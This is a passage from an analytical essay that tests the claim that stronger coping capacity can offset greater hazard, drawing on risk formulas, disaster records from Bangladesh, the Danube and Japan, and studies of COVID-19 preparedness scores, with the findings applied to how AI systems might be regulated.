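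Terrorists make the correlations worse because they choose their targets. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B, and so would recommend defending heavily against B alone.

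Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead with it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. Brown and Cox calculate that defending only against B would save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences would save 576,000. The conventional analysis leads to the worse recommendation because it leaves out what the attacker could learn.

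Criminals who misuse AI have the same advantage. Someone with a model that can break into computers can use it to look for a hospital that hasn't patched its software, and a high average level of protection across the country won't help that hospital.

Ezell and colleagues, who defended the terrorism formula, called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" and objected that toy examples prove nothing about real applications. In a reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox point out that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, and it also applies to systems A and B above. But a counterexample can't show how often the formula misleads in practice. That depends on how strong the correlations are, which nobody has measured for AI.

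The National Research Council took a position between the two sides. It accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but concluded that their product "is not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. In principle, it said, analysts could still multiply the terms if they estimated each one conditional on the others. For system A, this would mean using an uncontained share of 0.1 when the hazard is 1 and 0.5 when the hazard is 9, which gives the correct answer of 2.3. Instead of a single figure for capacity, a regulator would then need to know how well the response would work at each level of hazard, including levels that responders have never faced.

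The committee thought feedbacks, where a choice that affects one term also changes another, were harder to deal with. The offset claim would create such a feedback. If regulators allow more hazard wherever they believe capacity is high, they will approve the most dangerous systems where estimates of capacity are highest. Some of those estimates will be high because they are wrong, so the greatest hazards will tend to end up where people have most overestimated capacity.

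### What an average hides

Many organisations avoid division by combining the parts of risk into an index. INFORM scores each country from 0 to 10 on hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity, with higher scores being worse. It then multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

Risk = (Hazard and exposure)^1/3 × (Vulnerability)^1/3 × (Lack of coping capacity)^1/3

The formula takes the geometric mean of hazard, vulnerability and lack of coping capacity. Suppose a country scores 9, 4 and 2 on these. The product is 72 and its cube root is about 4.2, so the country gets a middling risk score despite its extreme hazard. A country that scores 3, 4 and 6 gets the same risk score, because it has weak institutions but faces much less hazard. If the first country's strong institutions failed, it would be in far more trouble than the second.

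Index designers often choose a geometric mean because it pulls the average towards the lowest number, which stops a good result from fully making up for a bad one. In INFORM's final step, however, low numbers are good, so the geometric mean hides more of the hazard than a plain average would. For scores of 9, 4 and 2, the plain average is 5 and the geometric mean is about 4.2.

INFORM's developers handle this differently when they combine indicators at lower levels of the index. According to Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, they reverse the scores, take a geometric mean and then reverse the result, to emphasise the higher risks. A simple version would subtract each score from 10, turning 9, 4 and 2 into 1, 6 and 8. The geometric mean of those is about 3.6, which reverses to 6.4. So the same country could score 4.2, 5 or 6.4, and the amount of hazard that good institutions can offset depends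 on which average the designers picked.

A combined score can also hide hazards within a single dimension. Japan has the highest natural hazard score of any country, 8.3, although four of its seven component scores are above 9. The auditors left it to the developers to decide whether this understates the danger. They also found that conflict and other human hazards dominate the combined hazard dimension, so the indicators for earthquakes, cyclones and coastal floods have a negligible relationship with the final index.

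None of this makes INFORM a bad index. Its scores and risk categories changed little when the auditors varied the weights, the averaging formulas and the treatment of missing data. The Joint Research Centre's *Lack of coping capacity* (2020) describes the index as "a simplified view of reality" that should be used with other sources. Humanitarian agencies mainly want to know which countries are likely to need help, and the choice of average makes little difference to the answer for most countries.

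It matters most for countries with lopsided scores, especially those that combine very high hazard with very good institutions. A policy of letting capacity offset hazard would, by design, produce more cases like that.

### The reply that the formula is only notional

Many people who use the formula would say that these objections miss the point, because they never meant it as arithmetic. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters and effective altruists, gives a version with five terms:

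Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Capacity × Response

He explains that this is "not meant to be an equation you plug numbers into" but a concise way to show the components of risk, and he accepts that the terms overlap. The equation would be a poor way to calculate risk anyway, because working it out from left to right makes risk grow with the size of the response. Wisner and colleagues' "pseudo-equation" and Hendrycks and Mazeika's "notional" formula come with much the same warning.

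The reply is a good one. If the formula is only a reminder that disasters have several causes, then it doesn't matter that the scores have no units or that the terms are correlated. But the reply also takes away the formula's support for the offset claim. All that remains is that risk rises with hazard and falls with capacity, and many different formulas fit that description. Here are three of them, applied to the earlier system (hazard 4, capacity 2) and the new one (hazard 8, capacity 4), with vulnerability at 3:

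| Formula | Earlier system | New system | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard × Vulnerability / Capacity | 6 | 6 | None |
| Hazard² × Vulnerability / Capacity | 24 | 48 | Doubles |
| Hazard × Vulnerability / Capacity² | 3 | 1.5 | Halves |

A notional formula gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Anyone who claims that doubled capacity makes up for doubled hazard has chosen the first row and is using the formula as arithmetic, so they have to answer the objections to the arithmetic.

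People under time pressure sometimes put numbers into the risk formula despite warnings against doing so. The US Congress required the Federal Emergency Management Agency to base some of its grants on threat, vulnerability and consequence. According to the National Research Council, the agency had neither the staff nor the time to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability at 1.0 for all of them. Threat counted for only 10 or 20% of the result and population dominated the rest, so the three-part risk score was roughly a measure of population.

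The same review describes a case where the framework worked well. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey wanted to protect one of its sites against a bomb, and a simulation showed that the damage could be worse than its engineers had thought. Analysts compared several combinations of structural reinforcement and physical security, and the Port Authority's leaders chose one that fitted their budget and tolerance for risk. Breaking the problem into parts helped them find a weakness and decide what to do about it. However, they were using the framework to choose protection against an existing threat, not to decide how much more hazard they could accept.

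An AI regulator can use the formula in the same way, and can draw some conclusions from it without numbers. If one system is no more hazardous than another and the response to it would be at least as good, then with everything else equal, it is no riskier. If hazard and capacity have both gone up, the regulator can't tell from the formula alone whether the risk has risen or fallen. It would have to find out how much harm responders actually prevent, and whether they still prevent it when the hazard is greater than the one they prepared for.

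## Has greater coping capacity reduced losses in past disasters?

In past floods, storms, droughts and earthquakes of familiar strength, prepared societies have usually lost far fewer lives than unprepared ones. They have fared poorly in events much stronger than those they had prepared for.

Researchers rarely measure coping capacity on its own. Cyclone shelters, embankments and building codes all save lives, but only shelters clearly count as coping capacity in the sense used here. Embankments reduce the flooding that reaches people, and building codes make houses less vulnerable. Coping capacity therefore accounts for only part of the declines in deaths described below.

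### Deaths across countries

Costa's *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2012) reports that studies have linked lower death tolls to higher incomes, less inequality, less corruption and more democratic government. In one of the best-known of these studies, published in 2005, the economist Matthew Kahn found that richer countries have no fewer disasters than poorer ones but fewer deaths from them.

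However, researchers who later examined 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008 found that year-to-year changes in income and institutions affected deaths only by changing how often floods happened and how intense they were. If that is right, better government saved people partly by reducing the hazard, perhaps through dams and drainage, and not by coping better once the water arrived.

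Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, studied 16,412 weather-related disasters between 1980 and 2016 from the records of the insurer Munich Re. They drew a circle around the centre of each disaster and estimated how many people and how much economic output lay inside it. They then calculated a mortality rate by dividing deaths by the number of people exposed. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, this rate fell more than sixfold, and the matching rate for economic losses fell nearly fivefold. Poorer countries improved fastest, although their mortality rate was still 4.4 times that of richer ones at the end of the period. Deltares' *New evidence* describes a similar decline in the share of exposed people killed by storm surges.

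This is strong evidence that the typical disaster has become less deadly for the people in its path. It is weaker evidence about the worst disasters, because Formetta and Feyen used each year's median rate, which a single catastrophe barely affects. They also didn't adjust for the strength of each event. Reporting has improved since 1980, and if the later records include more minor events, the median would fall even if nobody were better protected. Most of the improvement came early in the period, and the rate then levelled off. Total reported deaths showed no significant trend, and economic damage rose by about $2.6 billion a year.

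Early warning seems to reduce disaster deaths a great deal. According to *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024), mortality from floods and storms fell by 73% between 2000–2009 and 2014–2023 in countries with health early warning systems that use climate information, and by 21% in countries without them. But governments that set up these systems have probably also improved their hospitals and roads, so the warnings may not explain the whole gap.

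Income isn't the only factor in reducing disaster deaths, either. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* describes an investigation that looked for countries with unusually large falls in deaths, given their income and level of risk. It identified Bangladesh, Cuba, Indonesia, Mozambique, the Philippines and Vietnam. Some of them may have been lucky, since a search for the largest falls will also find countries that a severe storm happened to miss. In Cuba, at least, the change has lasted. A hurricane killed about 2,500 people in 1932, while Hurricane Dennis killed 16 in 2005 and Hurricane Sandy killed 11 in 2012, according to PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015).

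### Bangladesh's cyclones

Bangladesh has the most dramatic record of reducing disaster losses of any country. It lies at the head of a triangular bay, its coast is low and crowded, and about 40% of the world's recorded storm surges happen there. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) lists wind speeds and deaths for the country's cyclones since 1960. The table below combines some of those figures with figures for Cyclone Remal from the IFRC, the Red Cross federation. Some details about warnings and shelters come from *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026).

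| Year | Highest wind (km/h) | Deaths | Warnings and shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 223 | 500,300 | The national early warning system did not yet exist |
| 1991 | 225 | 138,958 | Warnings went out, but many people distrusted them; flooding left only two in five shelters usable |
| 1997 | 225 | 410 | After 1991, planners had decided that government offices in surge-prone areas should double as shelters |
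| 2007 | 250 | 4,234 | About 1,500 shelters; successful warnings and evacuation |
| 2024 | 111 | 16 | About 807,000 people went to 9,424 shelters |

Estimates of the 1970 death toll vary. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* puts it at 300,000, which would make the drop in deaths between 1970 and 2007 about 70-fold instead of nearly 120-fold. On either estimate, the 2007 storm killed far fewer people despite its stronger winds.

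Volunteers do much of the work. When the weather service forecasts a cyclone, they go through their villages with megaphones and hand-held sirens, then help children, pregnant women and frail or disabled people reach the shelters. Haque, Haider and colleagues (2022) count 76,000 of these volunteers in *Building Resilience from the Grassroots*, organised in 3,801 village units of ten women and ten men each. In the 1991 cyclone, when part of such a system was missing, many people who received the warning stayed at home because they didn't believe it, feared robbery or had no shelter to go to.

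In May 2008, about six months after Bangladesh's 2007 cyclone, Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar with winds of over 200 km/h and left more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead. Forecasters abroad had warned of the storm several days earlier, but Myanmar's authorities spread the warning badly and had made few plans. The two storms hit different coasts, so the comparison isn't exact, but poor preparation very likely contributed to Myanmar's much higher death toll.

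Wind speed is a poor guide to how dangerous a cyclone is, however, because the storm surge causes a large share of the deaths. Cyclones in 1974 and 1988 both had winds of 162 km/h, but the 1974 cyclone killed 50 people and the 1988 cyclone killed 9,590, even though Bangladesh had had 14 more years to prepare. The 1991 and 1997 cyclones also had equal winds, and Bangladesh's ability to cope could not plausibly have improved enough in six years to explain the whole of the more than 300-fold drop in deaths.

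Geography has helped too. Since 1991, every severe cyclone has come ashore either at the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest, or about 90 to 100 km west of Bangladesh's border, according to Md. Tariqul Islam, a geographer quoted in Bishop Grosseteste University's *BGU lecturers suggest improved disaster risk reduction policy for Bangladesh*. During Cyclone Bulbul in 2019, the forest slowed the winds by 20 km/h and low tide reduced the waves, PreventionWeb reports.

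Recent cyclones have also been much weaker. Alam notes that only one category 4 cyclone, the 2007 storm, has made landfall in Bangladesh since 1991. Four category 1 cyclones between 2013 and 2017 killed 94 people in total. Researchers often assume that wind damage grows with the cube of wind speed, as Neumayer, Plümper and Barthel do in *The Political Economy of Natural Disaster Damage* (2012). On that assumption, the 1970 cyclone's winds were about eight times as destructive as Remal's.

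According to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, just two storms, the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh and Nargis, caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009. A decade of low death tolls is therefore weak evidence about the next very strong cyclone. Bangladesh's preparations have very probably saved a great many lives, but nobody knows how many. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues acknowledge that there was no scientific evidence on the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns.

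### Forty-five pairs of disasters

A fairer test would compare disasters in the same place and account for everything that changed between them. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) attempts this with 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts from around the world. Both events in a pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart.

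For each pair, they scored how five things had changed between the earlier event and the later one:

| Item | What the score covers |
|---|---|
| Impact | Deaths (for floods only), direct and indirect economic losses, and harm to things like health or cultural heritage |
| Hazard | Mainly rainfall and flood severity, or the length and severity of a drought |
| Exposure | The people, area and assets affected, including any hotspots |
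| Vulnerability | Lack of awareness, precaution and preparedness, poor emergency management and poor coping capacity |
| Management shortcomings | Problems with infrastructure like levees and reservoirs, and weaknesses in measures like planning and warnings |

The scores ran from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase, with 0 for no change. When the researchers had figures to compare, they usually treated a change of less than about 50% as small. One member of a core group proposed the scores from a detailed report on the pair, and a second member checked them. The group then compared scores across pairs, and the report's authors reviewed the scores.

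This procedure makes careless scoring unlikely, but it can't remove hindsight bias. The scorers knew how each disaster had turned out, and knowing that losses fell may have made them more likely to conclude that preparation had improved.

Societies had usually learned from the earlier event. Management shortcomings decreased in 71% of the pairs of events, and vulnerability in 80%. For floods, changes in impact were correlated about equally with changes in hazard (0.64), vulnerability (0.60) and exposure (0.55). For droughts, changes in impact were not significantly correlated with changes in vulnerability. Kreibich and colleagues suggest that a measure that helps one group in a drought can hurt another, as when irrigation for farmers leaves less drinking water.

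The pairs in which the hazard stayed the same give the clearest evidence that preparation works. Losses fell in eight of these pairs, and vulnerability had fallen in all eight. Exposure had also fallen in five of the eight, so preparation can't explain the whole reduction in those five. But in Jakarta, losses were lower in the 2007 flood than in the 2002 flood even though exposure had greatly increased.

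Preparation can also reduce deaths even when the number of people at risk grows. Floods on the Piura river in Peru killed 366 people in 1998 and 159 in 2017, although the population had grown. Between the two floods, Peru set up new disaster agencies, introduced river forecasts and held evacuation exercises. The river's peak flow was about 18% lower in 2017, which must also have reduced deaths.

### When the later event was worse

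The offset claim requires losses to stay level when the hazard rises. The hazard increased in 18 of the 45 pairs, and the results that Kreibich and colleagues report for those pairs work out as follows:

| Change in hazard | Losses rose | Losses stayed the same | Losses fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly greater | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Much greater | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Societies kept losses level or reduced them in 6 of the 11 cases where the hazard was slightly greater, but in only 1 of the 7 where it was much greater. There are few cases, but they suggest that capacity can make up for a modest increase in hazard much more often than for a large one. The doubling of hazard in the earlier arithmetic would normally count as large on this scale.

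In Malmö, Sweden, a rainstorm of a severity expected about once in 24 years caused €6 million of damage. A few years later, in 2014, a storm expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the city's sewers, flooded basements and caused €66 million of damage. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam and made plans to reduce water demand. The drought that began in 2015 lasted four years, nearly emptied the city's reserves and did about €180 million of direct damage.

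Kreibich and colleagues give two reasons for such failures. Levees, reservoirs and sewers work only up to a design limit, beyond which they may stop protecting people altogether. People also tend to prepare for the disasters they remember, usually improving their defences after a large event and rarely in anticipation of a larger one.

Cape Town might have fared even worse without its new dam. That would show that capacity lowers risk, but not that it offsets a greater hazard.

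### The two exceptions

Losses fell despite a greater hazard in only two pairs of events. One pair was the 2002 and 2013 Danube floods in Germany and Austria. Peak flow at one gauge rose from 7,700 to 10,100 cubic metres per second, yet damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the floods, the two countries spent around €3.6 billion on protection, passed new laws and building codes, and reorganised their warning and emergency services to work together across state and national borders. In 2013, warnings reached many more people, who responded more effectively.

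The other exception was Barcelona, where damage from flash flooding fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018. The city spent about €136 million on drainage and other structures, four times the cost of the 1995 flood. It also installed a control system that uses rain gauges and water-level sensors to manage the drains in real time, and began working more closely with the regional government and the weather service.

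I find Barcelona the less convincing of the two, because the 2018 storm was not obviously a harder test of the city's defences than the 1995 one. It brought more rain, 45 mm compared with 38 mm, but over 21 hours instead of 4. That averages about 2 mm an hour in 2018 and nearly 10 mm an hour in 1995, and drains generally cope better with slow rain. These averages may hide short, violent bursts, though, and the researchers judged the 2018 storm slightly more hazardous overall.

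On the Danube, greater coping capacity more than offset a hazard increase of less than a third. Building that capacity took eleven years and cost billions of euros.

### Hazards also create capacity

Dangerous places with low losses often have good institutions because they are dangerous, so they don't prove that good institutions make danger tolerable. *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2011) found that earthquakes kill fewer people in countries more prone to them. Enforcing building codes does more good where earthquakes are frequent. The effect is weaker in poorer countries, where money has more urgent uses.

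Keefer and colleagues studied earthquakes from 1960 to 2005 and adjusted for their strength and location, so the result doesn't simply reflect where the worst ones struck. Frequent earthquakes give governments a reason to prepare, but they also found that corrupt governments and younger democracies responded less to the danger.

Neumayer and colleagues found the same pattern in the economic damage from earthquakes, floods and tropical cyclones. In 2009 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy killed almost 300 people and caused about $2.5 billion of damage. In Japan, which has far more experience with earthquakes, no earthquake of that magnitude or less caused more than $586 million of damage between 1980 and 2009.

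The comparison between Japan and Italy shows that Japan loses less in an earthquake of a given strength. Japan could still lose more to earthquakes overall, because it has many more of them and some are much stronger. Testing the offset claim would require checking whether hazard-prone countries lose more in total, without adjusting for strength. Neumayer and colleagues mention a study by Schumacher and Strobl that did this and found greater damage per person in countries with greater hazard. They criticise it for not adjusting for strength, which is a fair objection if the aim is to measure the benefit of preparation. But the result is still evidence that preparation has not fully made up for the extra hazard.

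Well-prepared countries also suffer some of the most extreme losses. The 1995 Kobe earthquake did about three times as much damage as Japan's third most damaging earthquake, and the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake did about ten times as much. Much of the harm came from fire in 1995 and from the tsunami in 2011, and earthquake-proof buildings do little to prevent either kind of damage. Neumayer and colleagues expect such outliers because a country that often faces strong hazards is more likely to meet one that exceeds its defences. People also put more property downstream of a dam they trust, so its failure does more damage.

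Preparing for a worse disaster than any in recent experience can reduce losses, as the Japanese town of Fudai shows. In the 1960s its mayor built a 16-metre sea wall, and critics ridiculed him for wasting public money. In 2011 the wall protected the town's 3,000 residents from a tsunami that washed over the smaller walls of nearby villages. The site was unusually favourable because the wall only had to close a gap between mountains.

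Timing can make preparation look more effective than it was. Governments tend to improve their defences after an exceptionally bad disaster, and the next one is likely to be milder whatever they do. Mozambique's floods killed at least 800 people in 2000 and about 90% fewer in 2013. The country had prepared and become less poor, but the 2013 floods were also less severe. The two death tolls alone don't show how much each change contributed.

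### How far the record carries over to AI

The best evidence that coping capacity reduces losses comes from hazards that recur in much the same form. Bangladeshi volunteers know what a cyclone warning means, and Japanese engineers have seen how buildings behave in many earthquakes. Oversight bodies could gain similar experience with common AI-assisted attacks such as fake emails. A new model that made such attacks slightly more effective might resemble the modest increases in hazard that societies often absorbed.

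A model with an ability that responders have never faced is more like Malmö's second storm. The offset claim is most useful to a developer in this situation, since a system no more hazardous than its predecessors needs little offsetting. Experience with one hazard also doesn't guarantee success with another. In July 2026, Bangladesh's disaster ministry had recorded 51 deaths from floods and landslides, according to BSS's *Flood, landslides claim 51 lives so far* (2026). That is more than three times Remal's toll.

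AI regulators have an advantage over flood managers because they can delay or stage a release while defenders prepare. But they may have only months to match improvements that took eleven years on the Danube. They would also have to judge capacity before any disaster, using something like the preparedness scores countries had before COVID-19, while Kreibich and colleagues could look back at what had happened.

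Kreibich and colleagues believe the measures that worked in Barcelona and on the Danube may also work against unprecedented events, if governments adopt them in advance. But losses did not fall in any of their seven pairs of events in which the second hazard was much greater.

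## Can coping capacity be measured before it is needed?

A regulator who wants to let coping capacity offset hazard has to judge that capacity in advance, usually from a score. The score can be imperfect, but countries that score well should do clearly better in a disaster than countries that score badly. Few scores have been tested this way on a large scale. Pandemic preparedness scores are an exception, because researchers published them for 195 countries in October 2019, at about the time the virus behind COVID-19 began to spread.

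### Two scores for pandemic preparedness

Those grades make up the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In 2019 the United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2.

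The World Health Organization (WHO) has a separate, voluntary assessment for countries, the Joint External Evaluation, which covers 19 technical areas. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, point out that the WHO designed it to track a country's own progress, not to compare countries. Researchers and politicians have used the average score across the 19 areas to compare countries anyway. Joint External Evaluation scores agree closely with Global Health Security index scores (a correlation of 0.82).

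Both scores measure more than coping capacity. They include outbreak prevention, and the Index also has a "risk environment" category, which covers things like political stability, inequality and infrastructure.

### The first results ran backwards

In the first months of the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths per million people, the opposite of what we would expect if preparedness saves lives. Haider and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. After they accounted for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths up to 1 July 2020. The share of people aged 65 and over did, with each extra percentage point associated with about 10% more deaths.

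They also checked how quickly 26 countries found their first case, up to 20 February 2020. Until then, every country's first case was linked to travel from China. The volume of air travel from infected Chinese cities explained most of the differences in speed. The preparedness scores explained very little more, even though they are partly meant to measure detection.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020 that all pointed the wrong way, and then follows 20 European countries for longer:

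| Date | Correlation between Index score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The scores hadn't changed, but the virus had reached more places. In July 2020, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates, and a year later they were among the five with the highest. Goldschmidt compares such countries to a castle that looks well defended because nobody has yet attacked it in force. Several early commentators praised Vietnam for doing well despite a mediocre score. Its daily cases stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021, but by that September it had more than 13,000 a day.

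So the early studies were partly unfair to the Index. They also show how easily a quiet period can be mistaken for capacity. A ranking of European governments by their results in the summer of 2020 would have put some of the eventual worst performers near the top.

### Counting the deaths

Global comparisons have a further problem, because countries with good health services also count their deaths more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) report this link in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. In places with weak testing, official figures have often counted only one death in 50 or 100. Most researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years. It includes people who were never tested and people who died of something else because the hospitals were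 full.

Age also matters, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people and the countries with the highest scores tend to have the oldest populations. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) studied the severity of the first wave in 85 countries. In simple correlations, higher scores went with greater severity. When they used methods that could separate overlapping causes, age had the largest effect and the epidemic's starting date also mattered, though better scores in the Index's detection category still went with slightly greater severity. They concluded that the puzzle came largely from oversimplified analysis.

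Removing an artefact doesn't show that the scores work, though, and two large studies that corrected for under-reporting and age reached opposite conclusions.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021 in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They analysed the infection rate separately from the share of infected people who died, to distinguish failure to stop the virus from failure to treat it. They adjusted both for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as age, altitude and national income, and for some health risks like obesity. Neither preparedness score was meaningfully linked with either outcome, and nor were measures of healthcare capacity. Trust and low corruption were linked with fewer infections. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country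 might have prevented about 40% of the world's infections. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) studied 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* and found that preparedness helped. For each country, they estimated how many people would have died of COVID-19 if each age group had the same death rate as in the United States, then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A country with 15,000 excess deaths and 10,000 expected at American rates has a ratio of 1.5. The correlation between Index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. When they accounted for income, an Index score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

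Both studies took their death estimates from the same institute, so their results differ mainly because of the analysis. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted the outcomes for income before adding the preparedness scores. Because rich countries tend to be better prepared, this method attributes to income any benefit that the two share, and may make preparedness look less useful than it was. Ledesma and colleagues included income and preparedness in the same calculation, which is a fairer test of preparedness.

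But their result depends on which estimate of deaths they use. When they replaced the institute's figures with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the link between the overall score and mortality disappeared. Many countries have no complete death records, so researchers have to estimate their tolls with statistical models. Two members of the team, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had also written the 2021 edition of the Index. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and the team reported the unfavourable check itself.

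### Preparedness or money

Wealth is the obvious rival explanation. Among Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, income per person predicted excess deaths in July 2021 as well as the Index did (−0.71 against −0.69). Four researchers from the *Lancet* study returned to this issue in *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024).

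Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, think that geography had hidden the benefit of preparedness. They analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories, and adjusted for income and corruption. Among the 142, higher scores on the Index predicted fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. For a non-island place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher would mean about 27 fewer. The scores did not predict excess deaths on islands. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders and keep the virus out.

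This is some of the best evidence for the Index. It uses the 2019 scores, which nobody could have adjusted in the light of the pandemic, and the same researchers had earlier found that infectious diseases in general caused a smaller share of deaths in countries with higher scores. The Index's failure for islands is still a problem, because a government relying on it in 2019 would have had no warning of the exception, which researchers found only afterwards.

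The newest study makes the role of wealth clearer. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link then faded. When they split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's list, the link weakened within each group and was no longer statistically significant in most years.

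Advanced economies averaged a score of 57.9 and emerging ones 47.4, and the emerging economies also had more excess deaths in the first two years. Plotting the two groups together produces a downward slope even if the score does little to predict differences in deaths within either group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the Index works better as a sign of a country's general strength than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

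Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Splitting 59 countries in two leaves small groups, so a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. They also needed complete monthly death records, so their sample over-represents richer countries. And wealth helps countries pay for laboratories and trained staff, so comparing only countries of similar wealth may hide some of the benefit of capacity.

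An offset nevertheless depends on the comparison among similar countries. Germany differs from Bolivia in many ways besides its score, and a rich country that raises its score by ten points doesn't change in all of those ways. A regulator needs to know what difference the ten points make when little else changes, which the pooled figures cannot show.

### Scores inside one country

Comparing American states avoids some of the differences that complicate international comparisons, because the states share a currency, a federal government and many laws. The National Health Security Preparedness Index grades them on more than a hundred measures. Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index*, found that the index did not predict excess deaths in the first six months of the American COVID-19 epidemic.

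That analysis was done early, with incomplete records. Boyce (2023) revisited the question in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, using better data, a second index and three separate periods of 2020. For both indices, better-prepared states had more excess deaths in spring and fewer in summer and autumn. Only one of the six results was statistically significant, a link between the first index and lower mortality in the summer. Boyce suspects that the virus reached many of the better-prepared states first, when doctors knew least about it. The later results are more encouraging, but a governor could not have known them in time to plan around them.

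Scores for natural hazards have a mixed record as well. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen and colleagues, 2017) compared five leading American indices with disaster outcomes in the southeastern United States. Four of them matched the pattern of property damage as their designers would expect, three matched deaths, and only two matched official disaster declarations. All five used indicators chosen for sensible reasons, but a score that predicts property damage may still not predict deaths, and planners can find out only by checking it against real losses.

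### The parts that predicted deaths

Some of the Global Health Security Index's six categories predicted outcomes much better than others. The correlations below are from Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 study, which adjusted for age but not income. The last column shows the result when Jang and colleagues entered all six categories into one model of excess deaths in 2021.

| Category | Correlation with excess deaths | Significant in the 2021 model? |
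|---|---|---|
| Prevention | −0.32 | No |
| Early detection | −0.25 | Yes |
| Rapid response | −0.34 | No |
| Health system | −0.29 | No |
| International norms | −0.21 | No |
| Risk environment | −0.59 | Yes |

Of the six categories, the risk environment had the strongest relationship with mortality in Boyd and colleagues' study. It was also the only one whose link with mortality held when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the other two sets of death estimates. Within this category, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60, the strongest of any item in Ledesma and colleagues' list.

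This weakens the offset claim in particular. Inequality, weak infrastructure and poor government make people more likely to come to harm, so most of the risk environment belongs under vulnerability. Rapid response and the health system are much closer to coping capacity, but they correlate less consistently with deaths. How well countries could run an emergency operation had almost no correlation with deaths (−0.03), and whether they rehearsed their plans had a weak one (−0.12).

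The categories overlap a good deal, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributes. Jang and colleagues warn against treating their results for the categories as independent effects. Hospitals and emergency teams surely saved many lives, but scoring them in advance did little to show which countries would lose the fewest people.

One reason may be that a capacity has no effect until somebody decides to use it. The United States had the highest preparedness score, but 40 of 57 high-income countries had lower age-adjusted excess mortality. Ledesma and colleagues blame strategies that varied by state, rules that delayed early testing, and mixed messages to the public. Goldschmidt argues that scoring preparedness would require forecasting what governments will and won't do, and considers that nearly hopeless.

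In *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues go further, saying that inequality has predicted how countries fare in pandemics while preparedness measures have not. The claim about inequality fits the evidence on the risk environment, but the claim about preparedness is too strong, given what Boyd and colleagues found outside the islands.

### What a better score might offset

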